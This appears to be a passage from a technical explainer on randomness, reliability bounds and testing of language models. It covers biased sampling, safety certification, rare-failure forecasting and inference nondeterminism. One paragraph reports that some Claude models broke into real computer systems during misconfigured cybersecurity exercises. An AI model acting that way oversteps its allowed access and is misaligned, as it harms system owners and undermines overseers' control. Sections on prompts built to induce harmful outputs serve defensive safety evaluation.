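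When nobody specifies the odds, models still have favourites. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for each of several kinds of random pick:

| Request | Most common answer | Share of calls | Share if random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 1% |
| Whole number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 10% |
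| Letter of the alphabet | G | 47% | 4% |
| Coin flip | Heads | 85% | 50% |

GPT-4o is now an old model, but its bias is far larger than anyone found in a coin or a die. The most biased person in the coin study got the starting side 60% of the time.

These results complicate the argument that a die is more predictable than a language model. A bet that GPT-4o would pick 7 would have won 97% of the time, while a bet on any number on a fair ten-sided die wins 10% of the time. GPT-4o was a poor substitute for a die because it was too predictable. With only ten possible answers, users could have measured its odds, but those measurements might not apply to a slightly different request. When Jang and colleagues told the model not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls, and other models most often picked other numbers.

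### When the average looks fair

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, shows how an average can hide this predictability. He had six recent models play a game in which two players each choose one of two letters, and one wins by matching the other. When the prizes are equal, a player should choose each letter half the time so that the opponent can't predict the choice. Across all six models, the choices were close to half and half.

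However, Foster also varied the order in which the prompt listed the two choices. The models nearly always picked whichever came first. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash each did so in at least 348 of 360 replies. An opponent who had seen the prompt could have guessed almost every move.

Foster also gave the models a simpler task, with no opponent, in which they had to match nine stated probabilities ranging from 1% to 99%. No model did this reliably by itself, and showing a model its previous choices did not solve the problem. The three commercial models are recent but are not their makers' most capable, so stronger ones may do better.

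A bias like this matters when someone has a reason to exploit it. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told models to act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers on each request. The prompt told them to choose each server with equal probability and explained that this was necessary to avoid being exploited. A truly random patrol would miss an attack on any given server 75% of the time. Over 1,024 calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C 70% of the time and server D only 0.1% of the time, so an attacker who noticed this and targeted server D would succeed 99.9% of the time.

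One or two answers reveal almost nothing about such a bias. *UnpredictaBench* contains 448 problems that each call for a random result. Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) collected 100 separate answers to each problem and counted a pass when a lenient statistical test could not distinguish them from true random samples. An ordinary random number generator passed on every problem. The best language model, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Super, passed on 32.6% of them, while GPT-5.4 passed on 15.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed on 4.7%. With only two answers per problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed on 97.8%.

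The models in those tests answered without reasoning first. When Abaskohi and colleagues let four of them reason at length, the scores rose by at most a few percentage points.

### Describing the odds without following them

The models fail to follow the requested probabilities even though they interpret the request correctly. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it chose A in all 200 calls. When asked to describe the distribution in a single reply, it gave 70% and 30%.

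They repeated the comparison on five tasks and measured the total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A perfect match scores 0, and always choosing A in the example above would score 0.3. On average, GPT-4o scored 0.52 when it produced one result at a time and 0.03 when it described the odds. Several rewordings, worked examples and step-by-step instructions for drawing at random all left the distance at 0.43 or more.

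Yang and Zhang found the same gap in a more realistic task. A fragment of genetic material matched two genes equally well, and the models had to assign it to one of them so that the final counts would reflect how active each gene was. All five models worked out that they should choose gene A 40% of the time, but they almost never chose it.

For some purposes, it is enough for a language model to describe the likely spread of answers instead of generating them one by one. Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents, asking the model to answer as a different imaginary person each time. Jang and colleagues put the same question to the same imaginary person 50 times, and in 57% of cases got the same answer every time. The combined answers were at a distance of 0.46 from those of real Americans. Asking the model once for the likely spread of answers reduced the distance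 to 0.22.

The softmax formula from the first section explains why raising the temperature often does little. On some of Jang and colleagues' tasks, the most likely answer scored more than 14 above the next. With a gap of 14, the second answer is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, times less likely than the first at temperature 1. At temperature 2, the highest that OpenAI's service allows, it is still about 1,100 times less likely. A 70/30 split between the two answers would need a temperature of nearly 17. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures of up to 10 on other models, which increasingly failed to give a readable answer.

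Raising the temperature helps more when the scores are less lopsided. On part of *UnpredictaBench*, Nemotron-3 Super's pass rate rose from about 5% at temperature 0.1 to about 40% at temperature 1.2.

Instruction training seems to be one source of the lopsided scores. Developers first train a base model to continue ordinary text, then train it to follow instructions and give good answers. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-trained versions on five simple distributions. The average distance from the target rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. For a fourth model, OLMo-2, whose developers released every intermediate version, the distance grew with each stage of this later training. Training Qwen further on other material, mostly computer code, did not have this effect.

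Gu and colleagues found something similar by reading a model's probabilities directly. When they asked an OLMo-3 base model for a random digit, it assigned each digit a probability between about 6% and 14%. The version trained to reason assigned the digit 3 a probability of 69%.

The evidence is mixed. Abaskohi and colleagues compared three small base models with their instruction-trained versions and found that the trained versions passed slightly more tests. The base models' answers varied more but sometimes included impossible values. Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. Jang and colleagues mostly used choices among two to five options, where a model needs little besides variety. Many *UnpredictaBench* problems involve unfamiliar distributions or computer code, so a model also has to work out what the range of results should be.

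### Partial repairs

Researchers have tried to make models follow stated odds more closely without leaving the whole task to another program. *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) adapts rejection sampling, a statistical method that turns random results with the wrong odds into results with the right ones.

Suppose someone has a fair coin but wants 1s 30% of the time. Out of 1,000 flips, about 500 are 1s and 500 are 0s. If she keeps every 0 and keeps each 1 with probability 3/7 (about 43%), she ends up with about 500 zeros and 214 ones, so about 30% of the flips she keeps are 1s.

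In Xiao and colleagues' version, an ordinary program flips a fair coin and the language model decides whether to keep each result. They compared this with asking the model for a flip directly, at 101 probabilities from 0% to 100%. Llama 3.1's average error fell from about 20 percentage points when asked directly to 6 with their method. Three other models also improved.

This works even though the model still has to make a random decision, because it makes that decision for only one of the two results and the program's coin supplies the rest of the randomness. If the model kept 48% of the ones instead of 43%, the final share of ones would be about 32%. The same error of five percentage points in a direct flip would give 35%.

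The wording of the request also helped, though it is unclear why. Llama's average error fell to about 12 percentage points even when Xiao and colleagues always proposed a 1, which gave the model no outside randomness. Llama's written reasoning often contained the wrong formula, and telling it to use the correct one made the full method slightly less accurate.

*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses no outside source of randomness. It first shows that a model's "random" text is not very random. When asked for strings made from 95 possible characters, the model Kimi K2.5 used only 29 of them.

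Their method has the model write two strings of 16 characters, shuffle each one and compare them position by position. The model writes a 1 if the first string's character comes later in the standard computer ordering, and a 0 otherwise. If both strings have the same biases, either character is equally likely to come later, so the biases largely cancel out. Ties count as 0, which leaves a small error. For example, if the two characters matched 4% of the time, 48% of comparisons would give a 1. The model then turns the 16 ones and zeros into a number between 0 and 1, and converts that number into the result it needs.

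Guo and colleagues tested five models on five distributions. In 24 of the 25 combinations, their two-string method came closer to the target distribution than either a direct request or an earlier one-string method. Their method still assumes that the two strings are independent, which is hard to guarantee when the same model writes both in one reply.

### What an ordinary random number generator does

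Computers usually produce random-looking numbers by arithmetic. A very small generator might multiply the current number by 5, add 3, divide by 16 and keep the remainder. Starting from a seed of 7, it gives 6, 1, 8, 11 and so on. Dividing each number by 16 gives a fraction between 0 and 1. This generator goes through all 16 possible numbers before it repeats, so each comes up equally often. Practical generators have far longer cycles and patterns that are much harder to detect.

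To flip a coin that should give a 1 on 30% of flips, the program gets a fraction from the generator and returns 1 if it is below 0.3. Like the casino die, the generator has known odds because someone designed it to have them and others tested it. Guo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karanjai and colleagues that ran NIST's randomness tests on both generators and language models. Python's generators passed over 87% of the tests, while the best language model passed fewer than a third.

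Many language models can write and run a short program that calls a random number generator. This usually solves the problem, but the Gemini models that Gu and colleagues tested wrote suitable code and still kept getting the same results, probably because the system that ran the code started from the same seed each time. Telling the models to base the seed on the current time fixed this for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 did not always follow the instruction.

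Putting a fresh random number in the request avoids the problem. In one example, Gu and colleagues gave a model the number 0.639 and asked it to choose among seven colours. The model multiplied 0.639 by 7 to get about 4.5, rounded down to 4, and took the colour at position 4 in a list numbered from 0, which was purple. This method turns the choice into a calculation with one correct answer, and models are much better at finding a correct answer than at choosing at random. Given different numbers each time, Qwen3 models with 8 billion or more parameters (the numerical values that a model learns in training) passed tests for both random digits and the normal distribution.

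Foster's models also followed stated probabilities closely once they could call a random number generator. But in the matching game, an opponent could still exploit most of them, because they had to choose which odds to use. In one version, matching on one letter paid a player four times as much as matching on the other. The player should still choose each letter half the time, since the opponent's prizes haven't changed and any preference would be easy to exploit. Without the generator, the models chose the better-paid letter 95% to 99.7% of the time. In the original experiment, 96% of human players made the same choice.

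## Mathematics of what can be bounded before and after testing

When researchers ask a language model to act as a die, they know the possible answers and how often each should come up. No such list exists for a contract summary. People can still bound what a model will do, partly by calculating from the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs and partly by testing it and counting the failures.

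### One text and all harmful texts

If the operator caps the length of a model's outputs, the possible outputs form a finite but very long list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰⁰ sequences of 500 tokens, roughly the length of a one-page summary. The softmax formula gives every one of them a probability above zero, so in that sense a model can write anything, whereas a twenty-sided die can't come up 21. Most of the sequences are gibberish, with probabilities so small that nobody will ever see them. The troublesome ones are bad texts that are rare enough to be missed in testing but likely enough to turn up among millions of users.

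It is easy to calculate the chance that an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, will produce a particular text. Finding the total chance of all summaries that leave out the termination fee is much harder. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) represents the possible replies as a tree, in which each token is a branch and each complete reply is a leaf. In principle, someone could check every leaf and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones, but there are far too many leaves. There is also no list of harmful texts, so a word filter, another model or a human moderator has to judge each one.

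Checking only the most likely texts isn't enough, because many tiny probabilities can add up. A million bad summaries, each with a one in ten million chance of being generated, would together make up 10% of the model's output.

### Proving something from part of the tree

Examining part of the tree can be enough to prove useful limits on the chance of a correct answer. Suppose a contract has a termination fee, and a user asks the model whether it does. The model answers "Yes" with a probability of 70% and "No" with 20%, and the other 10% covers thousands of replies that nobody has checked. The chance of a correct answer is then between 70%, if all the unchecked replies are wrong, and 80%, if they are all right.

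Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) built a program on this principle in *BEAVER*. It repeatedly extends the likeliest unfinished reply and runs a fixed checker on each finished one. It stops when only very unlikely replies remain or when it reaches its computing limit. They tested it on five open-weight models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, looking for leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic language. They used 300 prompts for each kind of failure, and each prompt included instructions meant to induce failures.

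They called a prompt risky if the chance of a bad reply was above 10%, and safe otherwise. For insecure code, the program reached these verdicts:

| Model | Risky | Safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 | 54 | 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 | 59 | 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 | 19 | 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 | 57 | 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 | 25 | 120 |

These proofs are real but narrow. The program left 40% to 54% of the prompts undecided, and a prompt that counts as safe may still produce insecure code one time in ten. The code replies were at most 32 tokens long because the computation grows quickly with length. Each verdict applies only to one prompt, one set of weights and a temperature of 1, and depends on the checker's definition of insecure code.

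Some other certified ranges are too wide to be of much use. In *Lumos* (2025), the certified range for the chance that the model Llama-3.2-3B would reply safely to one ordinary prompt was 8% to 100%.

Nazeri and colleagues search only for harmful replies, so they can prove a minimum probability of harm but no maximum. In one experiment, they asked Microsoft's Phi-4 about the ingredients of an explosive and counted any answer that named one of three acids as harmful. Ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful answers, which showed with 95% confidence only that their probability was below about 26%. With the same budget, the search proved that the probability was at least 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. A proven minimum above zero, however small, refutes a claim that the model will never give such an answer.

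### Making the list shorter

Operators can also shrink the set of possible texts. One common setting, called top-k, keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step and sets the probability of the rest to zero. If k is 50, there are about 10¹⁷ possible sequences of ten tokens instead of 10⁵⁰.

Another setting, top-p, keeps the smallest group of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, and p is 90%. The program keeps the first three, which add up to 95%, and divides each probability by 0.95 so that they add up to 100% again. The fourth token can no longer appear at that point in the text.

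Cut-offs like these remove much gibberish, but not errors to which the model assigns a high probability. If "No" has a probability of 20% and is wrong, both settings will usually keep it. Top-k may even keep a very unlikely token, because it selects tokens by rank. Nazeri and colleagues found a low-probability token that led to harmful answers whenever the program chose it. The token was consistently among the ten most likely, so a top-k of 10 would have kept it.

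A stricter method forces the output to fit a grammar, which is a set of rules for what counts as a well-formed answer. At each step, the program gives zero probability to every token that would break the rules and rescales the probabilities of the others. If the grammar allows only dates, the model can write 31/12/2026 but not other text. This guarantees the form of the answer but not its accuracy, so a model asked when a contract ends can still give the wrong date.

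The shortest useful grammar allows only "yes" or "no". Anyone can then list the model's possible outputs, as with a coin toss, but the odds change with the prompt. The model might say "yes" 88% of the time when asked whether a bridge can carry a ten-tonne lorry, and 40% of the time when the same question is worded differently. Someone with access to the probabilities can read off the odds for one prompt, but has to do so again for the next.

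Forcing an answer can also hide the model's uncertainty. Suppose that without a grammar the model would begin with "yes" 3% of the time and "no" 1% of the time, and would otherwise start a longer reply such as "It depends on the axle load". Rescaling turns 3% and 1% into 75% and 25%. The user sees what looks like a fairly confident "yes", although the grammar ruled out the model's most likely reply.

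### A limit that holds for every prompt

The odds change with the prompt, so a proof about one prompt has little bearing on the next. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) wanted a limit that would hold for any prompt, including deliberate attempts to trick the model. Their method adds a smaller guide model trained only on texts about the permitted subject, such as medical questions. The guide model never receives the user's request, so no trick in the request can affect it.

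The main model writes a reply, and the program works out how likely that reply is under each model. If the reply is much likelier under the main model than under the guide, the program discards it and tries again, and after T failed tries it declines to answer. The chance that a given text y gets through is then at most

2^(kN) × T × G(y)

where N is the number of tokens in the text, G(y) is its probability under the guide, and k is a number that sets how strict the comparison is. The reason is fairly simple. The program accepts a text only if its probability under the main model is no more than 2^(kN) times its probability under the guide, and T tries can multiply the chance by T at most. For a tax question of 20 tokens that the medical guide gives a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, with k at 2 and only one try, the limit is about 10⁻²⁸.

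This limit holds for every prompt, but it covers only one text at a time. Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about 10⁻⁹ per text for a service that answers ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic reply a year. If there were a million forbidden texts, each just within that limit, their combined probability could be as high as one in a thousand, or about 860 forbidden replies a day. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the limits for all forbidden texts is intractable, and instead test the largest limit across a sample of those texts.

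### Limits on the damage

Limiting the text a model can produce also does not by itself limit the effects of that text. A "yes" that opens a valve in a chemical plant can do more harm than a long, unrestricted draft that a person reads and throws away.

Capping the damage from a model's errors is often easier than estimating how likely they are. Suppose a shop lets a model decide on refunds, and an ordinary program rejects any amount above $50 and stops after 200 refunds a day. The shop can't lose more than $10,000 a day in refunds, whatever the model writes or customers say to it. This calculation doesn't require knowing the model's odds of error. But the cap covers only refunds, not the harm from a rude reply or a promise that a customer later tries to enforce.

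### The rule of three

Proofs don't yet cover long replies to prompts that nobody has seen in advance, so most evidence of reliability comes from testing. The simplest result is a run of tests with no failures. This limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be, but doesn't show that it is zero.

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A run of 300 clean results would therefore be unlikely if the failure rate were 1% or more.

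To get a general formula, statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean series would have a chance of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. The rule of three uses 3/n as the 95% upper limit on the failure rate.

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
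|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 3 million | about one in a million |

Nazeri and colleagues allow for error in both directions, which gives a slightly more cautious bound of about 3.7/n. A single failure raises the total number of runs needed to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1% from 300 to about 470.

The 95% describes the method, which will set a limit below the true failure rate in at most 5% of uses. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this particular model fails less than 1% of the time. That chance would also depend on what people had reason to believe before the test.

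The runs have to be independent, which is easy to get wrong with a language model. If an operator sets the temperature to zero, controls the batch and sends the same contract 300 times, the result is one run repeated 300 times. At a higher temperature, the 300 summaries may count as separate runs, but they show only how the model handles that contract. To learn about contracts in general, the operator needs 300 different ones chosen at random. Someone also has to notice the failures, because a checker who overlooks that a summary omits the termination fee will record that run as a success.

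A rate below 1% may be too high. A company that summarises 1,000 contracts a day could get an average of up to ten bad summaries a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that for some requests, harmful answers appeared only after 10,000 or more attempts. A tester who stopped after 300 clean attempts could have correctly reported a rate below 1%, but would have been wrong to conclude that the model always refused.

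### One failure in a billion hours

The rule works for hours as well as for runs. In civil aviation, an often-quoted requirement for critical systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. To support that by testing, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take about 340 years.

The requirement is less extreme than it looks. According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), it corresponds to roughly a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

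Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached similar figures at NASA's Langley Research Center. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see it fail once. If they tested 10,000 copies at the same time, the average wait would be 114 years.

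Butler and Finelli also considered whether fixing faults during testing would help. Engineers can record how the failure rate falls as they remove each fault and extend the trend to predict the rate after later repairs. Butler and Finelli did this for six experimental programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. But as a program improves, the remaining faults take longer to appear. On the fitted trends, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

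Littlewood and Strigini describe the same law of diminishing returns. The faults that cause the most failures are the easiest to find, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Their main argument uses Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with some belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence comes in. For someone who starts with no useful knowledge and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, they derive the probability that the system will run for another t hours without one:

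t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. This person would need to have already seen a billion hours without failure to expect an even chance of a billion more. The rule of three requires three times as many hours because it uses a stricter standard than an even chance.

Someone who starts with a strong belief in the system needs less testing, but then most of the confidence comes from the belief. Littlewood and Strigini looked for evidence that might justify such a belief, such as the developers' record. If a method has produced n successful systems out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next one will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%, which is far too low for an aircraft. They concluded that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not enough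 to reach the confidence required.

They didn't claim that such reliable software can't exist. They mention American telephone switches that reportedly kept to a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. But people knew this from observing very many switches in use, whereas passengers would want to know how reliable an aircraft is before they fly in it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that part of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, also acknowledges that it is very hard to demonstrate ultra-high reliability with statistical tests.

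Language models can be quicker to test than flight computers because testers can run inputs faster than they would arrive in normal use. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs every second, and testers can't run a ten-hour flight in much less than ten hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives only one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the million-year test would take about 16 months. A model that summarises a few contracts a day is closer to this case, because testers can send it thousands of contracts at once.

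Testers must also decide whether each answer is correct, which mostly removes the advantage. To support a claim that the error rate is below one in a million, a company would need 3 million summaries without an error. If a lawyer took ten minutes to check each one, the work would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. A program could check the answers much faster, but its own mistakes would then limit what the test could show.

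### Why the limit lapses when the inputs change

A test result applies to the operational profile, the mix of inputs from which the tests came. Suppose that a model leaves out something important in 0.1% of standard leases and 5% of leases with handwritten changes. If 90% of a company's leases are standard, the overall failure rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

Now the company buys a rival that writes on everything, and the mix becomes half and half. The failure rate rises to 2.55%, although the model has not changed. The earlier claim of "below 1%" was correct but no longer applies. It would have been misleading from the start if the testers had used only standard leases, because 300 of those would have produced no failures about 74% of the time.

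Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about ordinary software. They say that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in, and that the same operating system fails much more often at some sites than at others. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another. This is a practical form of the generality problem, because testers have to decide which group of cases their result describes.

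Even small changes in the input can matter for language models. Angell and colleagues had one model reword harmful requests, without trying to make them more effective, and then estimated how often other models would comply. The new wording sometimes changed the probability of compliance by several orders of magnitude. People who want a model to fail will also look for wordings that work, so their requests are far from a random sample.

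Changing the system itself has a similar effect. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that the evidence for a reliability claim expires when the model, the documents it draws on or its software tools change. A developer who updates a model every few months may never have time to collect 3 million clean runs on any one version.

Tests can also leave out situations that turn out to matter. In 2026, during cybersecurity exercises, some of Anthropic's Claude models broke into real computer systems because a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic later wrote that it had seen no warning of misbehaviour this serious in its checks before release. It has since added tests of such situations, including a misconfigured exercise that the model can't solve within the rules.

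### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one a stated share of the time.

Suppose a company wants a model to identify the notice period in a contract from four options. It first gives the model 99 questions whose answers the company already knows. For each question, it calculates a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer, so a higher score means a worse prediction. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest. To be right at least 90% of the time, it takes the 90th score, say 0.8, as its cut-off.

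From then on, the company keeps every option with a score of 0.8 or less, that is, every option the model gives a probability of at least 20%. If the model gives 55% to 30 days, 30% to 60 days, 10% to 90 days and 5% to no notice, the set contains 30 days and 60 days. A person can then look up which is correct.

The guarantee follows from counting. If nothing distinguishes the new question from the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. In 90 of those places, the score is no higher than the cut-off, so the set includes the correct answer. The argument does not assume that the model's probabilities are accurate. If they are poor, the guarantee still holds but the sets get larger, and a set that contains all four options is useless even though it includes the correct answer.

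The counting argument requires the old and new questions to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely. This assumption fails if the company starts handling a new kind of contract. Pan and colleagues note that it also fails for data streams in which each item depends on earlier ones, such as the messages in a conversation.

The 90% is also an average over questions. A company could get it from eight standard contracts for every handwritten one, with 95% success on the standard contracts and 50% on the handwritten ones. The average would then greatly overstate the success rate for someone with a handwritten contract.

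Open-ended answers cause another difficulty because nobody can score every possible summary. The company could have the model write 20 summaries and apply a cut-off to those, but if all 20 leave out the termination fee, no cut-off will select a good one.

Bounding very rare failures takes many test questions here, as it does in ordinary testing. To guarantee 99% with a cut-off like the one above, the company needs at least 99 questions with known answers, and to guarantee 99.9999% it needs at least 999,999. With fewer, the only set that satisfies the guarantee is the set of all possible answers.

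### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, tried to reduce the amount of testing needed by extrapolation. A request can be dangerous even if the model has refused it so far. One request may have a one in a thousand chance of producing a harmful answer and another a one in a billion chance, but a single try will probably look the same for both. The team measured this chance for each request in a small test and used the highest values to predict what would happen with many more requests.

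The prediction relies on a regularity from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the highest flood in a century. Take the natural logarithm of the highest chance expected among a given number of requests, and drop the minus sign. According to the theory, this number should shrink by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. With invented figures, in which it halves each time, the pattern looks like this:

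| Number of requests | Logarithm without the minus sign | Highest chance for any one request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 14% |

A developer who tested 1,000 requests would find none with more than a 0.03% chance of causing harm. From the trend, the developer could still predict that among 100,000 requests, one would probably cause harm about 14% of the time.

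Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how dangerous the worst request would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. On average they were off by a factor of about 50, which suggests that some missed by far more. They were too low 34% of the time, which would give a developer false confidence. A method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests, instead of looking at the extremes, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

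Most of these experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes a single pass through the model. But the model could give a real user the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each request and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

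They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when each request gets one answer. This chance can be high even if each request is very unlikely to produce a harmful answer. With 100,000 requests that each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

Sampling many answers to every request takes a lot of computation, which Angell and colleagues found a way to reduce. They alter the model's internal calculations so that it gives harmful answers more readily, sample from the altered version, and then correct for the alteration by counting an answer that is 1,000 times more likely in the altered version as a thousandth of an answer. In their tests, this matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights and works poorly for any kind of harmful answer that the altered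 version seldom gives.

Finding realistic examples of a rare behaviour is a related problem. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for making a model produce rare behaviours, such as swearing or switching languages, in the way it would naturally produce them. No earlier training method did better than sampling from the model until the behaviour appears and then training a copy on those examples. This simple method needs examples to train on, so it helps little when a behaviour is so rare that nobody has managed to sample it.

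Forecasts need a stronger assumption than the rule of three. Both the rule and the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues assume that the test requests are like the later ones, but the method also assumes that the trend continues beyond anything the testers have seen. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten most dangerous requests in the test, so a few unusual ones can distort the forecast. They checked the method on deployments at most about 1,000 times larger than the test, whereas a popular service may receive billions of requests. Attackers may also change their requests once they see which ones nearly worked, which the study did not test.

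## Laboratory experiments that send the same prompt twice

On a shared server, a model's probabilities for a given prompt shift slightly from one run to the next, although most of the calculations so far have treated them as fixed. At temperature zero the program always takes the most likely token, so if the same prompt gets two different answers, the probabilities must have differed slightly between the runs. Researchers have used repeated prompts to find out where these differences come from, and they now know how to remove most of them.

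### Why the order of a sum matters

A computer keeps only a limited number of digits and rounds after each step. In an example from the Thinking Machines Lab post, a program that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because 0.1 is too small to register beside such a large number. If it works out 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. In another demonstration, a program added the same eight numbers, whose true total is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

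A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token it writes, and the order of the sums changes with the size of the batch. In a September 2025 post, Horace He traced varying answers to this change in order. He showed that a common explanation, that the many cores of a graphics chip work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. A chip that multiplies the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times gets exactly the same result every time.

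When a batch contains many requests, the chip can give each core a whole sum to compute. With only a few requests, that would leave some cores idle, so the program may split each sum among several cores and add up the parts. For example, a chip that keeps three significant digits might have to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. A single core rounds 1,004 to 1,000 after adding the first 4, and does the same after each of the others, so it ends at 1,000. If two cores share the work, one adds 1,000 and 4 and gets 1,000, the other adds 4 and 4 and gets 8, and the total of 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Each method gives the same result every time, but a user who sends the same request twice may get different results if it lands in a large batch first and a small one second.

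Such differences usually have no effect on the text, because the most likely token remains much more probable than any other. They matter when the top two tokens have almost the same probability. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, give the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and". If "eggs" has a probability of 50.0% and "butter" has 49.9%, a tiny change in rounding can make "butter" more likely. The program then calculates every later token from a different text.

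### One prompt, a thousand times

Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model wrote 80 different replies of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, so a tester who compared only the first 100 would have found no differences. After that, 992 replies said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City", both of which are true. The 992 replies then diverged from one another at later points.

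He then replaced the routines that add up numbers with batch-invariant versions, which add in the same order whatever the batch size. With the new routines, all 1,000 replies were identical.

Different wording is much more common than a different result. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave two models 1,319 school maths problems at temperature zero under three levels of server load. On 790 problems, the text of Qwen3-30B's reply changed with the load, but its final answer changed on only 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 problems and the final answer on 16. Qwen3-30B's accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% throughout, so someone looking only at the average would have missed the changes in individual answers.

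### The price of exact repetition

Batch-invariant routines are slower because they can't adapt to the size of the batch. He's first version took 55 seconds to write 1,000 short replies, and an improved version took 42. The standard software took 26. Later that month, LMSYS reported an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a widely used program for running models on servers. LMSYS recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

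The slowdown can also affect people who never asked for exact repetition. *LLM-42 (2026)* describes a test in which only one of the 11 requests in a batch needed a deterministic answer. The whole batch had to use the slower routines, and the number of tokens per second fell by 56%.

Two systems from November 2026 come much closer to normal speed. Serving software normally chooses among many fast routines depending on the batch. Xin and colleagues noticed that many of these routines are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary because the software switches between them. Their system, Detent, keeps the fast routines but fixes the few values that determine which one the software uses. *BlockLock* (2026) instead fixes the shape of the batch.

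| System | Extra time compared with standard software |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, first version (September 2025) | 112% |
| Thinking Machines Lab, improved version (September 2025) | 62% |
| SGLang's deterministic mode (September 2025) | 34% on average |
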